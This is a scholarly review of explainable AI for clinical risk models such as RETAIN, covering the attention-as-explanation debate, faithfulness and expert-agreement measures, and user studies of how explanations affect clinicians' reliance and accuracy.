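Many papers, including RETAIN, had claimed or implied that attention weights explain predictions. Researchers in language processing began to test this claim with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). The texts included film reviews, news and hospital discharge summaries. In one clinical task, a recurrent network predicted from a discharge summary, on average 1,858 words long, whether the hospital had assigned the patient a diabetes code. Another task was to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia. The inputs were words rather than sequences of medical codes.

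One test of attention weights is based on the idea that if they show importance, they should agree with other measures of it. One such measure is the gradient, which is how much the prediction changes when a word is changed slightly. On two clinical tasks, Kendall's tau between attention and gradients was only 0.40 to 0.47, which means the two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Measuring importance by deleting one word at a time gave similar figures.

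Jain and Wallace also tested whether different attention weights would have changed the prediction. First they shuffled each document's weights among its words 100 times, and often found that the prediction hardly moved, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. Then they searched for the most different weights that kept the output within 0.01 of the original. For one negative film review, the model had concentrated on "waste", but moving the attention to "was" gave practically the same result. They concluded that a reader can't say the model made its prediction because it attended to particular words.

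Patients whom the model classified as diabetic were an exception, because changing their attention weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these patients' summaries are strong evidence of diabetes. Summaries of patients without diabetes contain no such words, so the weights can be distributed in almost any way without changing the prediction. The same may be true of patients with low heart-failure scores, whose risk is low largely because certain codes are missing from their records.

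Serrano and Smith tested only whether attention identifies the most important inputs to the attention layer. They removed inputs by setting their attention weights to zero in models that classify reviews by rating or questions by topic. Removing the sentence with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but it left the model's decision unchanged in at least 84% of documents. They then removed inputs in order of importance until the decision changed, and compared ranking by attention with ranking by gradient. In every model that combined information across words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did.

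Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each document. No actual model had produced the new weights. Their second objection was that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed better checks. The simplest is to retrain the model with equal weight on every word, to test whether it needs attention at all. On the news tasks, equal weights barely reduced performance, so those tasks are of little use for evaluating attention. On the diabetes task, they lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same model from eight random starts. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied widely between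 runs, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace found alternative weights.

Next they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. For diabetes, one such model matched the original F1 score of 0.775 with considerably different attention weights. This supports Jain and Wallace's main point, though the alternative weights were less extreme than theirs.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simpler model that reads each word without its neighbours. On diabetes, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the original model's weights and 0.503 with weights from a model that imitates the original. The original weights must therefore contain information about which words matter. On anaemia, however, the imitating model's weights worked as well as the original ones.

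Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They agreed that their results are a reason for caution about treating attention as the one faithful explanation, so the two sides ended up disagreeing less than their papers' titles suggest.

### What the dispute means for RETAIN

Most of the evidence against attention concerns weights on hidden states, whereas RETAIN applies its weights to code embeddings. Attention did much better in the models from both critical papers that were closer to RETAIN's design. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients on the clinical tasks rose to between 0.75 and 0.77. In Serrano and Smith's models that did not mix information across items, attention ranked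 items about as well as gradients or better, although ranking by the product of the two was often better still.

RETAIN's contribution scores also depend on the embeddings, not only on the attention weights. A model can make up for a small attention weight with a large vector, as Pruthi and colleagues observed in some of their models, but in RETAIN a large embedding would show up in the contribution score.

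However, in those simpler text models, a word's attention score came from the word itself, whereas in RETAIN a code can also change the weights on other codes. The contributions leave out this effect. Jain and Wallace's gradients also left it out, because they were calculated with the attention weights held fixed. We therefore can't conclude from the figure of 0.75 that the effect is unimportant in RETAIN.

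*Self-Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks for Diagnosis Prediction* (2025) tested RETAIN and other models that use MIMIC-III records to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. The researchers deleted parts of each record and correlated each part's weight in the explanation with the resulting change in the prediction. The correlation was 0.19 for RETAIN, 0.21 to 0.30 for three other attention models, and 0.59 for the researchers' own model, SHy.

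This is a poor result for RETAIN, but the comparison with SHy is less fair than it looks. SHy sorts a patient's diagnoses into up to five groups and weights each group, while RETAIN weights about 18 separate diagnoses, which are harder to rank. The researchers noticed that one version of SHy scored 0.74 just by putting all the weight on one group and leaving the others empty. RETAIN's result also depends on which of its numbers is used to measure a diagnosis's importance. The visit weight α would probably do badly because it is the same for every code at a visit. A contribution score applies to only one of the many diagnoses the model predicts at once.

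So the objection about mixed hidden states does not apply to RETAIN, but the best direct evidence still gives little reason to assume its explanations are faithful. To check this for a single risk such as heart failure, a team would have to run the deletion test on its own model.

### Agreement with experts

Asking experts whether an explanation makes sense tests its plausibility, which some studies report separately from faithfulness. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026), which uses heart tracings instead of medical records, measures faithfulness by altering the highlighted part of a tracing and recalculating the risk score. It then measures how much of the highlighting falls within the part of the heartbeat where a relevant change should appear. The second measure uses only the explanation and that marked region, so it would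 be the same even if the model had ignored the region.

Written explanations are harder to score. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for scoring explanations that language models write in medicine, psychology and cosmology. For each task, a language model drafted a list of criteria from published research, and experts decided on the final version. One criterion for sepsis is that an age over 65 makes rapid progression more likely. The experts left about 90% of the criteria unchanged, perhaps partly because it is easier to accept a reasonable draft than to think of what it lacks.

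A second language model then scores each explanation in four steps:

1. It splits the text into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It rejects claims that the patient's data do not support or that do not help explain the prediction.
3. It groups the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to, and gives each group 1 for full agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement or 0 for none.
4. It gives each claim the best score of any group it belongs to and averages over all claims, counting rejected ones as 0.

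An explanation with two fully matching claims, one partial match, one irrelevant claim and one unsupported claim would score 2.5 out of 5, or 0.5. In an example from Havaldar and colleagues, two models correctly predict a high risk of sepsis. The explanation that mentions that the patient is 37 and visibly distressed scores low, while the one that mentions a temperature of 102°F and a fast heart rate scores high.

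To check the scoring, annotators reviewed 295 claims from 35 explanations and mostly agreed with the language model. The annotators were doctoral students in machine learning, but experts had trained them and also examined 10 to 20 examples for each task. The scores therefore seem a reasonable measure of whether an explanation resembles expert reasoning.

These scores do not measure faithfulness, which Havaldar and colleagues treat as a separate quality. The scoring uses the patient's data, the prediction and the text, but doesn't test whether changing the data changes the prediction. Two models that gave the same prediction and explanation for a patient would get the same score, even if one had relied on the patient's temperature and the other on a doctor's order for a blood culture. A language model trained on a large amount of medical text can produce the reasons a clinician would give,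 whatever led to its prediction.

The score can even penalise a faithful explanation. If the second model's explanation correctly cited the blood culture order as the reason for predicting sepsis, experts might consider this irrelevant and give it 0. Expert agreement becomes more useful once a team has shown by deletion that its explanations are faithful. A low score then points to a problem in the model, which is relying on something that experts would not.

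## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation can be faithful to the model and agree with expert opinion without improving clinicians' decisions. Clinicians may skip it, misread it, or take it as one more reason to accept a wrong prediction. To test whether it helps, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without it, the kind of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim called application-grounded. Several teams have done this, mostly with photographs, scans or short written cases rather than sequences of visits like those RETAIN processes.

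### What a test has to compare

A sound test measures clinicians' decisions in three conditions: alone, with the model's prediction, and with the prediction plus an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the parts of the scan that most affected the prediction. Without the prediction-only condition, the researchers would have credited the explanation with the full gain of 6 percentage points. The prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of those points, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant.

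The order of the conditions can also affect the results. If everyone sees the explanation last, their decisions may improve because of practice or worsen because of boredom, rather than because of the explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning people to conditions at random or by varying the order.

The test must also include cases where the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* covers only cases where the advice was correct, as its researchers acknowledge. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the advice more often, even a green tick next to the prediction, will raise their accuracy.

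### More trust, and no more correct decisions

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they have to observe how far people change their decisions after receiving the model's advice. Neither measure shows whether the decisions were correct.

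Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right.

An explanation can make clinicians trust a model more without making their decisions more accurate. In an invented example, a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and clinicians follow its right advice 90% of the time and its wrong advice 60% of the time. For simplicity, the example assumes they are correct whenever they reject wrong advice and mistaken whenever they reject right advice, so they decide correctly for 80 patients. If an explanation raises the two rates to 95% and 80%, clinicians follow the model more often but still decide correctly for only 80 patients.

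| | Prediction only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (correct decisions) | 72 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected (mistakes) | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong advice followed (mistakes) | 12 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct decisions) | 8 | 4 |
| Correct decisions in total | 80 | 80 |
| Times clinicians followed the model | 84 | 92 |

Clinicians now follow the model for 92 patients instead of 84, and would probably say they trust it more, but they still make 80 correct decisions, the same number as if they had copied the model every time. A test that included only cases where the model was right would have shown correct decisions rising from 90% to 95%.

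In general, if a model is right in a share p of cases, and an explanation raises the rate of following right advice by a and of following wrong advice by b, then

change in the share of correct decisions = p × a − (1 − p) × b

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0. The same explanation would add 2.5 correct decisions per 100 if the model were right about 90 of 100 patients, and remove 2.5 if it were right about 70. An explanation that helped staff at one hospital may therefore not help those at another, where the model may be less accurate.

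The total also doesn't show that the kind of mistake has changed. Suppose that following wrong advice means sending a sick patient home, while rejecting right advice means ordering an unnecessary scan. With the explanation, doctors then order four fewer unnecessary scans but send four more sick people home, which most would consider a bad exchange.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, a doctor in specialist training, to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The participants judged 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone at the first stage and saw a model's estimate at the second. At the third, they also saw parts of earlier images that the model treated as similar, with heat maps.

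Participants' average error in estimating a fetus's age was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw its explanation. The improvement from seeing the estimate was statistically significant, but the further improvement from the explanation was not. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have been more accurate on average if they had used its estimates unchanged. The task was unfamiliar, because sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age from measurements, not from how it looks.

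With the explanations, six of the ten participants became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect, calculated from these ten changes, ranges from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. The experiment was therefore too small to rule out either a useful benefit or a slight harm.

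Estimates in this task are not simply right or wrong, so Nicolson and colleagues define reliance by how a participant's estimate changes. A participant relies on the model if their second estimate is closer to the model's than their first. This reliance is appropriate if the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate. Suppose a fetus is 140 days old, a sonographer first estimates 160 days, and the model estimates 145. Moving to 150 is appropriate reliance, and staying at 160 is under-reliance. If the model had estimated 175, moving to 170 would have been over-reliance. One weakness of this definition is that it counts a move of one day the same as a move of fifteen.

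By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with the estimate alone and 69.2% with the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. With the explanation, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, even though the model performed better than its users.

After seeing the explanations, participants' average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, a change too small to be statistically significant with ten people. Their confidence in their own estimates rose by a small but statistically significant amount.

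Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but there were exceptions. The participant whose error rose the most, by 4.6 days, wrote that it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its estimates. Nicolson and colleagues also cite a prescribing experiment in which doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with its influence on their prescriptions. This is another reason to be cautious about ratings like those Bergomi and colleagues collected.

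Clinicians in larger groups also differ in whether explanations help them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists judged images of skin lesions, first with only a model's prediction and then with an explanation as well. Their average accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

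### Lay people and physicians when the model is wrong

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, the largest of these experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, and examined correct and incorrect advice separately. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

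The lay people had to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs, ten of which the model had classified correctly. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. One display showed only the model's prediction and confidence. The other three each added a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote these explanations after the network had made its prediction, so they don't necessarily show what the prediction was based on. When the network misclassified one harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's irregular features as if they were signs of cancer.

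With AI, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The changes in percentage points for each display were:

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The invented example showed the same pattern, but here the benefits outweighed the harm because the model was right about ten of every twelve images. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation added 4.8 points on the images the model got right and subtracted 6.5 on the images it got wrong. If people kept following the advice at the same rates, the written explanation would be worse than the bare prediction once the model's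 accuracy fell below about 58%.

The overall differences between the displays were not statistically significant. The extra harm from wrong written explanations was only just significant, and it was one of many comparisons. Lay people also followed correct predictions with poor written explanations more than those with poor explanations of other kinds. Three dermatologists had rated the quality of each explanation, so this suggests readers were responding to the prose rather than the quality of the reasons.

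The physicians had a much harder task, typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. Without AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. AI assistance raised this by about 21 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 with the written explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

The model's wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians from the model's errors. But the physicians were right 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who gave a wrong diagnosis alone and then copied a different wrong diagnosis from the model would show no drop in accuracy, despite relying on the model completely.

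The same problem affects their measure of deference. They call participants deferential if none of their final answers were correct when the model was wrong. Physicians saw two or three such cases on average. If they ignored the model and were right 11.5% of the time on these cases too, about three-quarters would still get every one wrong and count as deferential. Participants with low accuracy are more likely to meet this definition whatever they think of the model, which may partly explain why the deferential group had done worse without AI.

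Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred more than the physicians did. This comparison avoids the difference in task difficulty between the two main groups, but it still has the problem with the measure.

The written explanations may also have helped physicians recognize when they might be mistaken. The correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the written explanation. Recognizing their likely mistakes could lead physicians to refer the right patients to a dermatologist. For lay people, however, wrong predictions with written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

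Half of the design tested when to show the AI's suggestion. Some participants answered before seeing it, and others saw it from the start. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. Among physicians who got written explanations, however, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the suggestion from the start. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. This seems sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest because final accuracy was similar either way.

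### Doctors misled despite their training

In a chest X-ray trial from 2022, training offered less protection. The trial included 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight X-rays with advice, supposedly from an AI system, that was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes drawn around the abnormal areas, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's own.

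When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical examples. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that they may have had too few cases with wrong advice to detect a real difference. Physicians also accepted advice faster when it came with boxes, whether it was right or wrong.

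The boxes were probably more useful because they showed physicians where to look for the patient's broken rib, while the typical example showed someone else's. When the advice correctly identified a broken rib, 64% of the physicians with boxes gave the correct diagnosis, compared with 46% of those with a typical example.

The trial didn't test the prediction alone, so it can't show whether either explanation was better than none. The physicians also didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so we don't know how many of them the wrong advice misled. Radiologists made the explanations by hand to imitate a very good system, and real software may not do as well.

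In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues deliberately gave the model faults. They showed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without explanations. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that two of the cases came without any AI, to measure how accurate the participants were on their own.

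Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had made systematically biased, including one whose bias concerned patients over 80. The explanations showed this bias by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Low bone density is common in old people, but it doesn't help a doctor diagnose pneumonia.

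Jabbour and colleagues report that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with an ordinary model's predictions and explanations than without AI. This gain includes the effect of the predictions, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce the drop.

This is the most troubling result for supporters of explanations, because the conditions should have been ideal. The explanations showed what was wrong with the model, and the participants had the medical knowledge to see that the highlighted features were irrelevant. Perhaps they didn't look closely, or noticed the odd highlighting but didn't conclude that the prediction was unreliable. If so, a short lesson on interpreting the highlighting might have helped. The participants were also answering an online survey, and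 might have been more careful with a real patient.

### Evidence from structured patient data

A heart-failure model that uses medical codes would give explanations much more like SHAP values than heat maps. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tests such explanations on 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience ordering blood products before operations. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a model's recommendation. The recommendation came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and an interpretation in clinical language. Every clinician saw all three versions, and the researchers varied the order.

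Clinicians accepted the model's recommendation most when it came with the clinical interpretation. The researchers measured acceptance by how far clinicians moved towards the model's answer. If a doctor plans to order two units of blood, the model recommends six, and the doctor then orders five, the doctor has moved 75% of the way. On average, senior hospital doctors moved 34% of the way with the recommendation alone, 57% with SHAP values added, and 73% with both SHAP values and the clinical interpretation. For junior doctors, the figures were 51%, 59% and 73%. Ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability rose with acceptance.

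This is good evidence that clinicians rely more on a recommendation when someone translates the SHAP values into medical terms, but it isn't evidence that they order blood more appropriately. Reliance also rose in the invented example, from 84 patients to 92, without benefiting anyone. To show a benefit, the researchers would have to include wrong recommendations and compare the orders with what each patient turned out to need.

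*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust in AI. Trust increased in five, did not change significantly in three, and rose or fell depending on the explanation in two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. Because the review's outcome is trust, it can't establish whether explanations improve decisions. Rosenbacke points out that trusting wrong advice can harm patients as much as distrusting right advice.

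Only three of the ten studies used tables of patient data. One didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part. The other two, by a team led by Naiseh, were about cancer drugs. In one, 41 medical practitioners decided whether to accept a system's recommendations about chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

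Interviews by the same team suggest why. Some physicians and pharmacists skipped the explanations because these were long, slowed them down or seemed redundant. Others misunderstood them, or read them only to confirm what they already thought.

Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of incorrect predictions led clinicians to make poorer treatment decisions. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that adding an explanation made no significant difference to health professionals' trust in a model, their satisfaction with it or their understanding of how it reached its recommendation. Most already had a positive view of the model's output without an explanation, and those with less expertise found it more helpful.

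Evidence from structured data is more limited than evidence from images, and it mostly concerns clinicians' acceptance. It gives no clear sign that listing the contributing factors helps clinicians catch a model's mistakes.

### What might account for the differences

Expertise is the most obvious possible reason for the difference. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's explanation against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This fits the lay people's results, but it fits less well with the hospital clinicians whom biased models misled. Those clinicians may not have had a firm diagnosis in mind, though, because the patients were difficult to diagnose.

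Explanations may help doctors more when they have less experience of the task. Rosenbacke describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists read X-rays with and without marks explaining the AI advice. The marks significantly improved accuracy in the first group but not among the radiologists. However, the title of Gaube's paper includes the phrase "correct explainable AI advice", so the result doesn't show how the less experienced doctors would have responded to wrong advice.

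The content of the explanation probably matters too. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that looks for recognised signs of melanoma in an image and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Fourteen dermatologists annotated the 3,611 images used to train it. The explanation names the signs and outlines where they are, so a dermatologist can check whether each one is really there. If a sign isn't there, the diagnosis has less support.

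The researchers tested this system on 116 clinicians, whose confidence and trust increased with the explanations. A later experiment with the same kind of explanation produced the accuracy gain among the 76 dermatologists. The sonographers, by contrast, had never used heat maps to analyse images, and one complained that the boxes often "bore no relationship to the test image". The written explanations in the experiment by Xu and colleagues used medical terms, but they were added to justify a prediction that another model had already made.

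Written explanations can still help physicians. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave physicians radiology cases with a large language model's diagnoses, presented in different formats. Accuracy was 7.2% higher with a step-by-step account of the reasoning than with the diagnosis alone, and 9.7% higher than with a list of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues believe the steps helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. The results may differ from those of the skin experiment because step-by-step reasoning gives a doctor more claims to disagree with than a short justification does.

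These experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and models, so each explanation for their different results is a guess. To test one properly, a team would have to change only one factor. For example, it could show the same predictions to doctors of the same kind, giving half of them signs the model had used and the other half a fluent justification written afterwards.

### Testing a risk model on patient records

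Most of these experiments used cases with a definite answer, such as melanoma or a broken rib. A predicted 24% risk of heart failure cannot be marked right or wrong for a single patient, because the patient will either develop it or not. A team testing explanations for a heart-failure model therefore needs a different way to score clinicians' decisions.

Researchers can ask clinicians to estimate each patient's risk of, for example, heart failure, and compare the estimates with what happened. The usual score is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with 1 for heart failure and 0 for none, so lower is better. Suppose an explanation leads a doctor to raise her estimate from 10% to 30% for each of ten patients. If three of them develop heart failure, her average score improves from 0.25 to 0.21. If only one does, it worsens from 0.09 to 0.13. This comparison shows whether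 the explanation made her estimates more accurate or only brought them closer to the model's. Researchers should also record what she would do, such as order a heart scan, because a better estimate doesn't help a patient if the decision stays the same.

The team also needs enough misleading predictions. It could choose past patients for whom the model's predictions were wrong, or train a second model with a known fault, as Jabbour and colleagues did. Suppose 50 clinicians in each condition judge ten patients, two of them with misleading predictions. Each condition then provides 400 judgements made with accurate predictions but only 100 made with misleading ones. If the explanation raised the rate at which clinicians followed misleading predictions from 60% to 80%, as in the invented example, the test would probably detect it. The test could easily miss a rise from 60% to 70%, especially since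 judgements by the same clinician tend to resemble each other.

Including more misleading predictions would make the test more precise, but participants might notice that the model was often wrong and become unusually suspicious. The extra errors would also distort the overall accuracy, since the model used in the clinic would be wrong less often. The team can correct this distortion by measuring the explanation's effect separately for good and bad advice, then weighting the two results by how often the clinic should expect each kind.

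## Letting clinicians check a single prediction

In most of these experiments, the explanation showed clinicians what had influenced the model and left them to judge whether the prediction was right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is why explanations so often fail. In Fok and Weld's view, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the answer is correct.

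### The verification argument

In their clearest example, an AI system answers whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. A person who sees only "yes" can accept it blindly, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall, and she has to solve the maze herself only if it does. A valid route confirms the "yes", but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove the answer wrong, because another route may exist.

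Fok and Weld want what they call complementary performance, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone. They imagine a system that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let anyone recognise a correct answer with certainty. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone can accept the correct answers and do the rest herself:

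0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Even this very poor system raises her accuracy by two percentage points. Without the explanations, she couldn't tell which 10% of its answers to accept.

Fok and Weld support the theory with 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five the person and system together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, where the explanation did not allow verification, the team outperformed both only three times. In those three, the team also did so when people saw only predictions and confidence scores.

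This striking pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allowed verification. The five successes came from mazes, trivia and other questions with a settled answer, so the type of task may explain them as well as the type of explanation. The only medical task on the list, choosing treatment for sepsis, is among the failures.

Fok and Weld also treat verification as a matter of degree, which makes their theory hard to refute, because any explanation that helps can be said to have made checking easier. For example, the highlighting that improved radiologists' accuracy on chest X-rays could count as verification because it showed them where to look.

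A list of the most important factors behind a prediction rarely makes it easier for a clinician to check. If the model is wrong for a reason that looks sensible, the list falsely reassures her. She may also reject a correct answer because the reason looks odd, and even if she only becomes suspicious, she still has to work out the answer herself. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can help by revealing a glaring fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but they think this seldom happens.

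A checkable explanation can still be of little use if it covers only the recommended option. Suppose the maze has three exits and the system recommends the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the route to that exit won't help much, because the person needs to compare it with the routes to the other two. Similarly, breathlessness can come from heart failure, pneumonia or chronic lung disease, and a display that gives only the evidence for heart failure doesn't show that it is the most likely cause.

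### Two displays for one patient

The invented patient from the RETAIN example had a predicted heart-failure risk of 56%. One display could show the contribution score of each code, and another could show the dated entry behind the code, with any test result that bears on it:

| Code | Contribution display | Record display |
|---|---|---|
| Valve disease, recent visit | +1.43 | Entered 9 September, when the doctor ordered a heart ultrasound. Ultrasound on 16 September: valves normal |
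| Hypertension, recent visit | +0.71 | Entered 9 September. Blood pressure that day: 152/91 |
| Hypertension, older visit | +0.11 | Entered 12 March. Blood pressure that day: 158/94 |
| Skin disorder, older visit | +0.01 | Entered 12 March. No test |

With the contribution display, a clinician can add the four numbers to the model's constant and confirm that they give 56%. This takes a minute and checks only the arithmetic. She can also check whether the ranking looks sensible, which it does because valve disease often leads to heart failure. But she must search the record to find out whether the patient has valve disease, and this could take several minutes if the record is long.

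With the record display, the clinician could see the problem in seconds. The doctor had entered a code for valve disease as a suspicion, and the ultrasound ruled it out. A model like RETAIN receives the code but not the ultrasound result, so the clinician can use the result as independent evidence about whether the code is correct.

The record display doesn't show that valve disease matters far more to the score than the skin disorder, so a busy clinician might start with the wrong entry. A sensible design would use the model's reasons to order the entries and the record to check them.

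Neither display shows what is missing from the patient's record. If the record omits a heart attack treated at another hospital, every listed entry could be correct and the predicted risk could still be far too low.

She also can't verify the risk itself. In the earlier example, deleting the valve code and rerunning the model lowered the predicted risk to 15%. Nothing in today's record can confirm that figure, because it refers to an event that hasn't happened yet. Checking the entries tells her whether the model's inputs were true, but not whether it calculated the right risk from them.

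Fok and Weld acknowledge that many outcomes depend partly on chance and on facts nobody recorded, so no explanation can make predictions about them fully checkable. They describe two loan applicants with identical details and predictions, one of whom repays while the other defaults. If appropriate reliance means following advice that turns out to be right, a lender who followed both predictions relied on the system appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, despite having no way to tell the applicants apart.

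They would rather judge a person's reliance on the system by the strategy behind it, which should be to follow the system when it is likely to do better than she would. For heart failure, a clinician can learn whether the model is likely to do better only from how it and doctors have performed on many patients. She can learn from one patient's record that this patient may be an exception, for example because an important code is wrong.

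Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. If a system says a maze has a solution and draws a route, the route proves the answer right, even if the system didn't use it to reach that answer. This argument is convincing for mazes but less so for risk scores, because a clinician can check the reasons given for a score but not the score itself. If the model didn't use those reasons, confirming them doesn't help her judge the score. The record display should therefore list entries whose deletion changes the prediction.

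### Contesting a prediction

Lipton set two conditions for explanations that let people contest an automated decision. The explanation must state its reasons as falsifiable claims, and people must have a way to dispute those claims and change the decision if one proves false. He was thinking of people affected by decisions, such as loan applicants, but the conditions also suit a clinician who disputes a risk score.

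The contribution display does badly on both. "Valve disease contributed 1.43" is a claim about the software, and an engineer could prove it false only by redoing the calculation. A patient with healthy valves can't dispute the number, because it correctly describes the calculation even if the record wrongly lists valve disease. The display also gives the clinician no reliable way to correct the result, because subtracting 1.43 from the score doesn't give the risk the model would predict from the corrected record.

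An ultrasound can disprove an entry such as "this patient has valve disease", so the entries in the record display meet Lipton's first condition. Whether the display meets the second depends on the clinic. Someone must be able to correct the entry, run the model again and reconsider any decision based on the old score, such as a referral. If the software updates its scores only once a month, the corrected score may come too late to affect the patient's care.

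RetainVis comes closer to letting users contest a prediction because they can edit the record and immediately see the new prediction. It also lets them raise or lower how much an item in the record contributes to the prediction, without showing that any claim is false. Such adjustments may be useful for exploring the model, but they overrule the prediction rather than contest it.

Neither display lets a clinician dispute the percentage itself. If she doubts it, she needs to be able to report her doubt to someone who can test the model on the clinic's patients.

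### How clinicians checked predictions in AICare

AICare, the tool in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, combines parts of both displays. It feeds a patient's visits and test results into a recurrent network with attention, and plots the predicted risk across visits as a curve. Hovering over a visit shows the test values from that date. A list ranks the measurements by importance, and selecting one draws its history over the risk curve. A language model writes a short summary with advice, and another view compares the patient with others.

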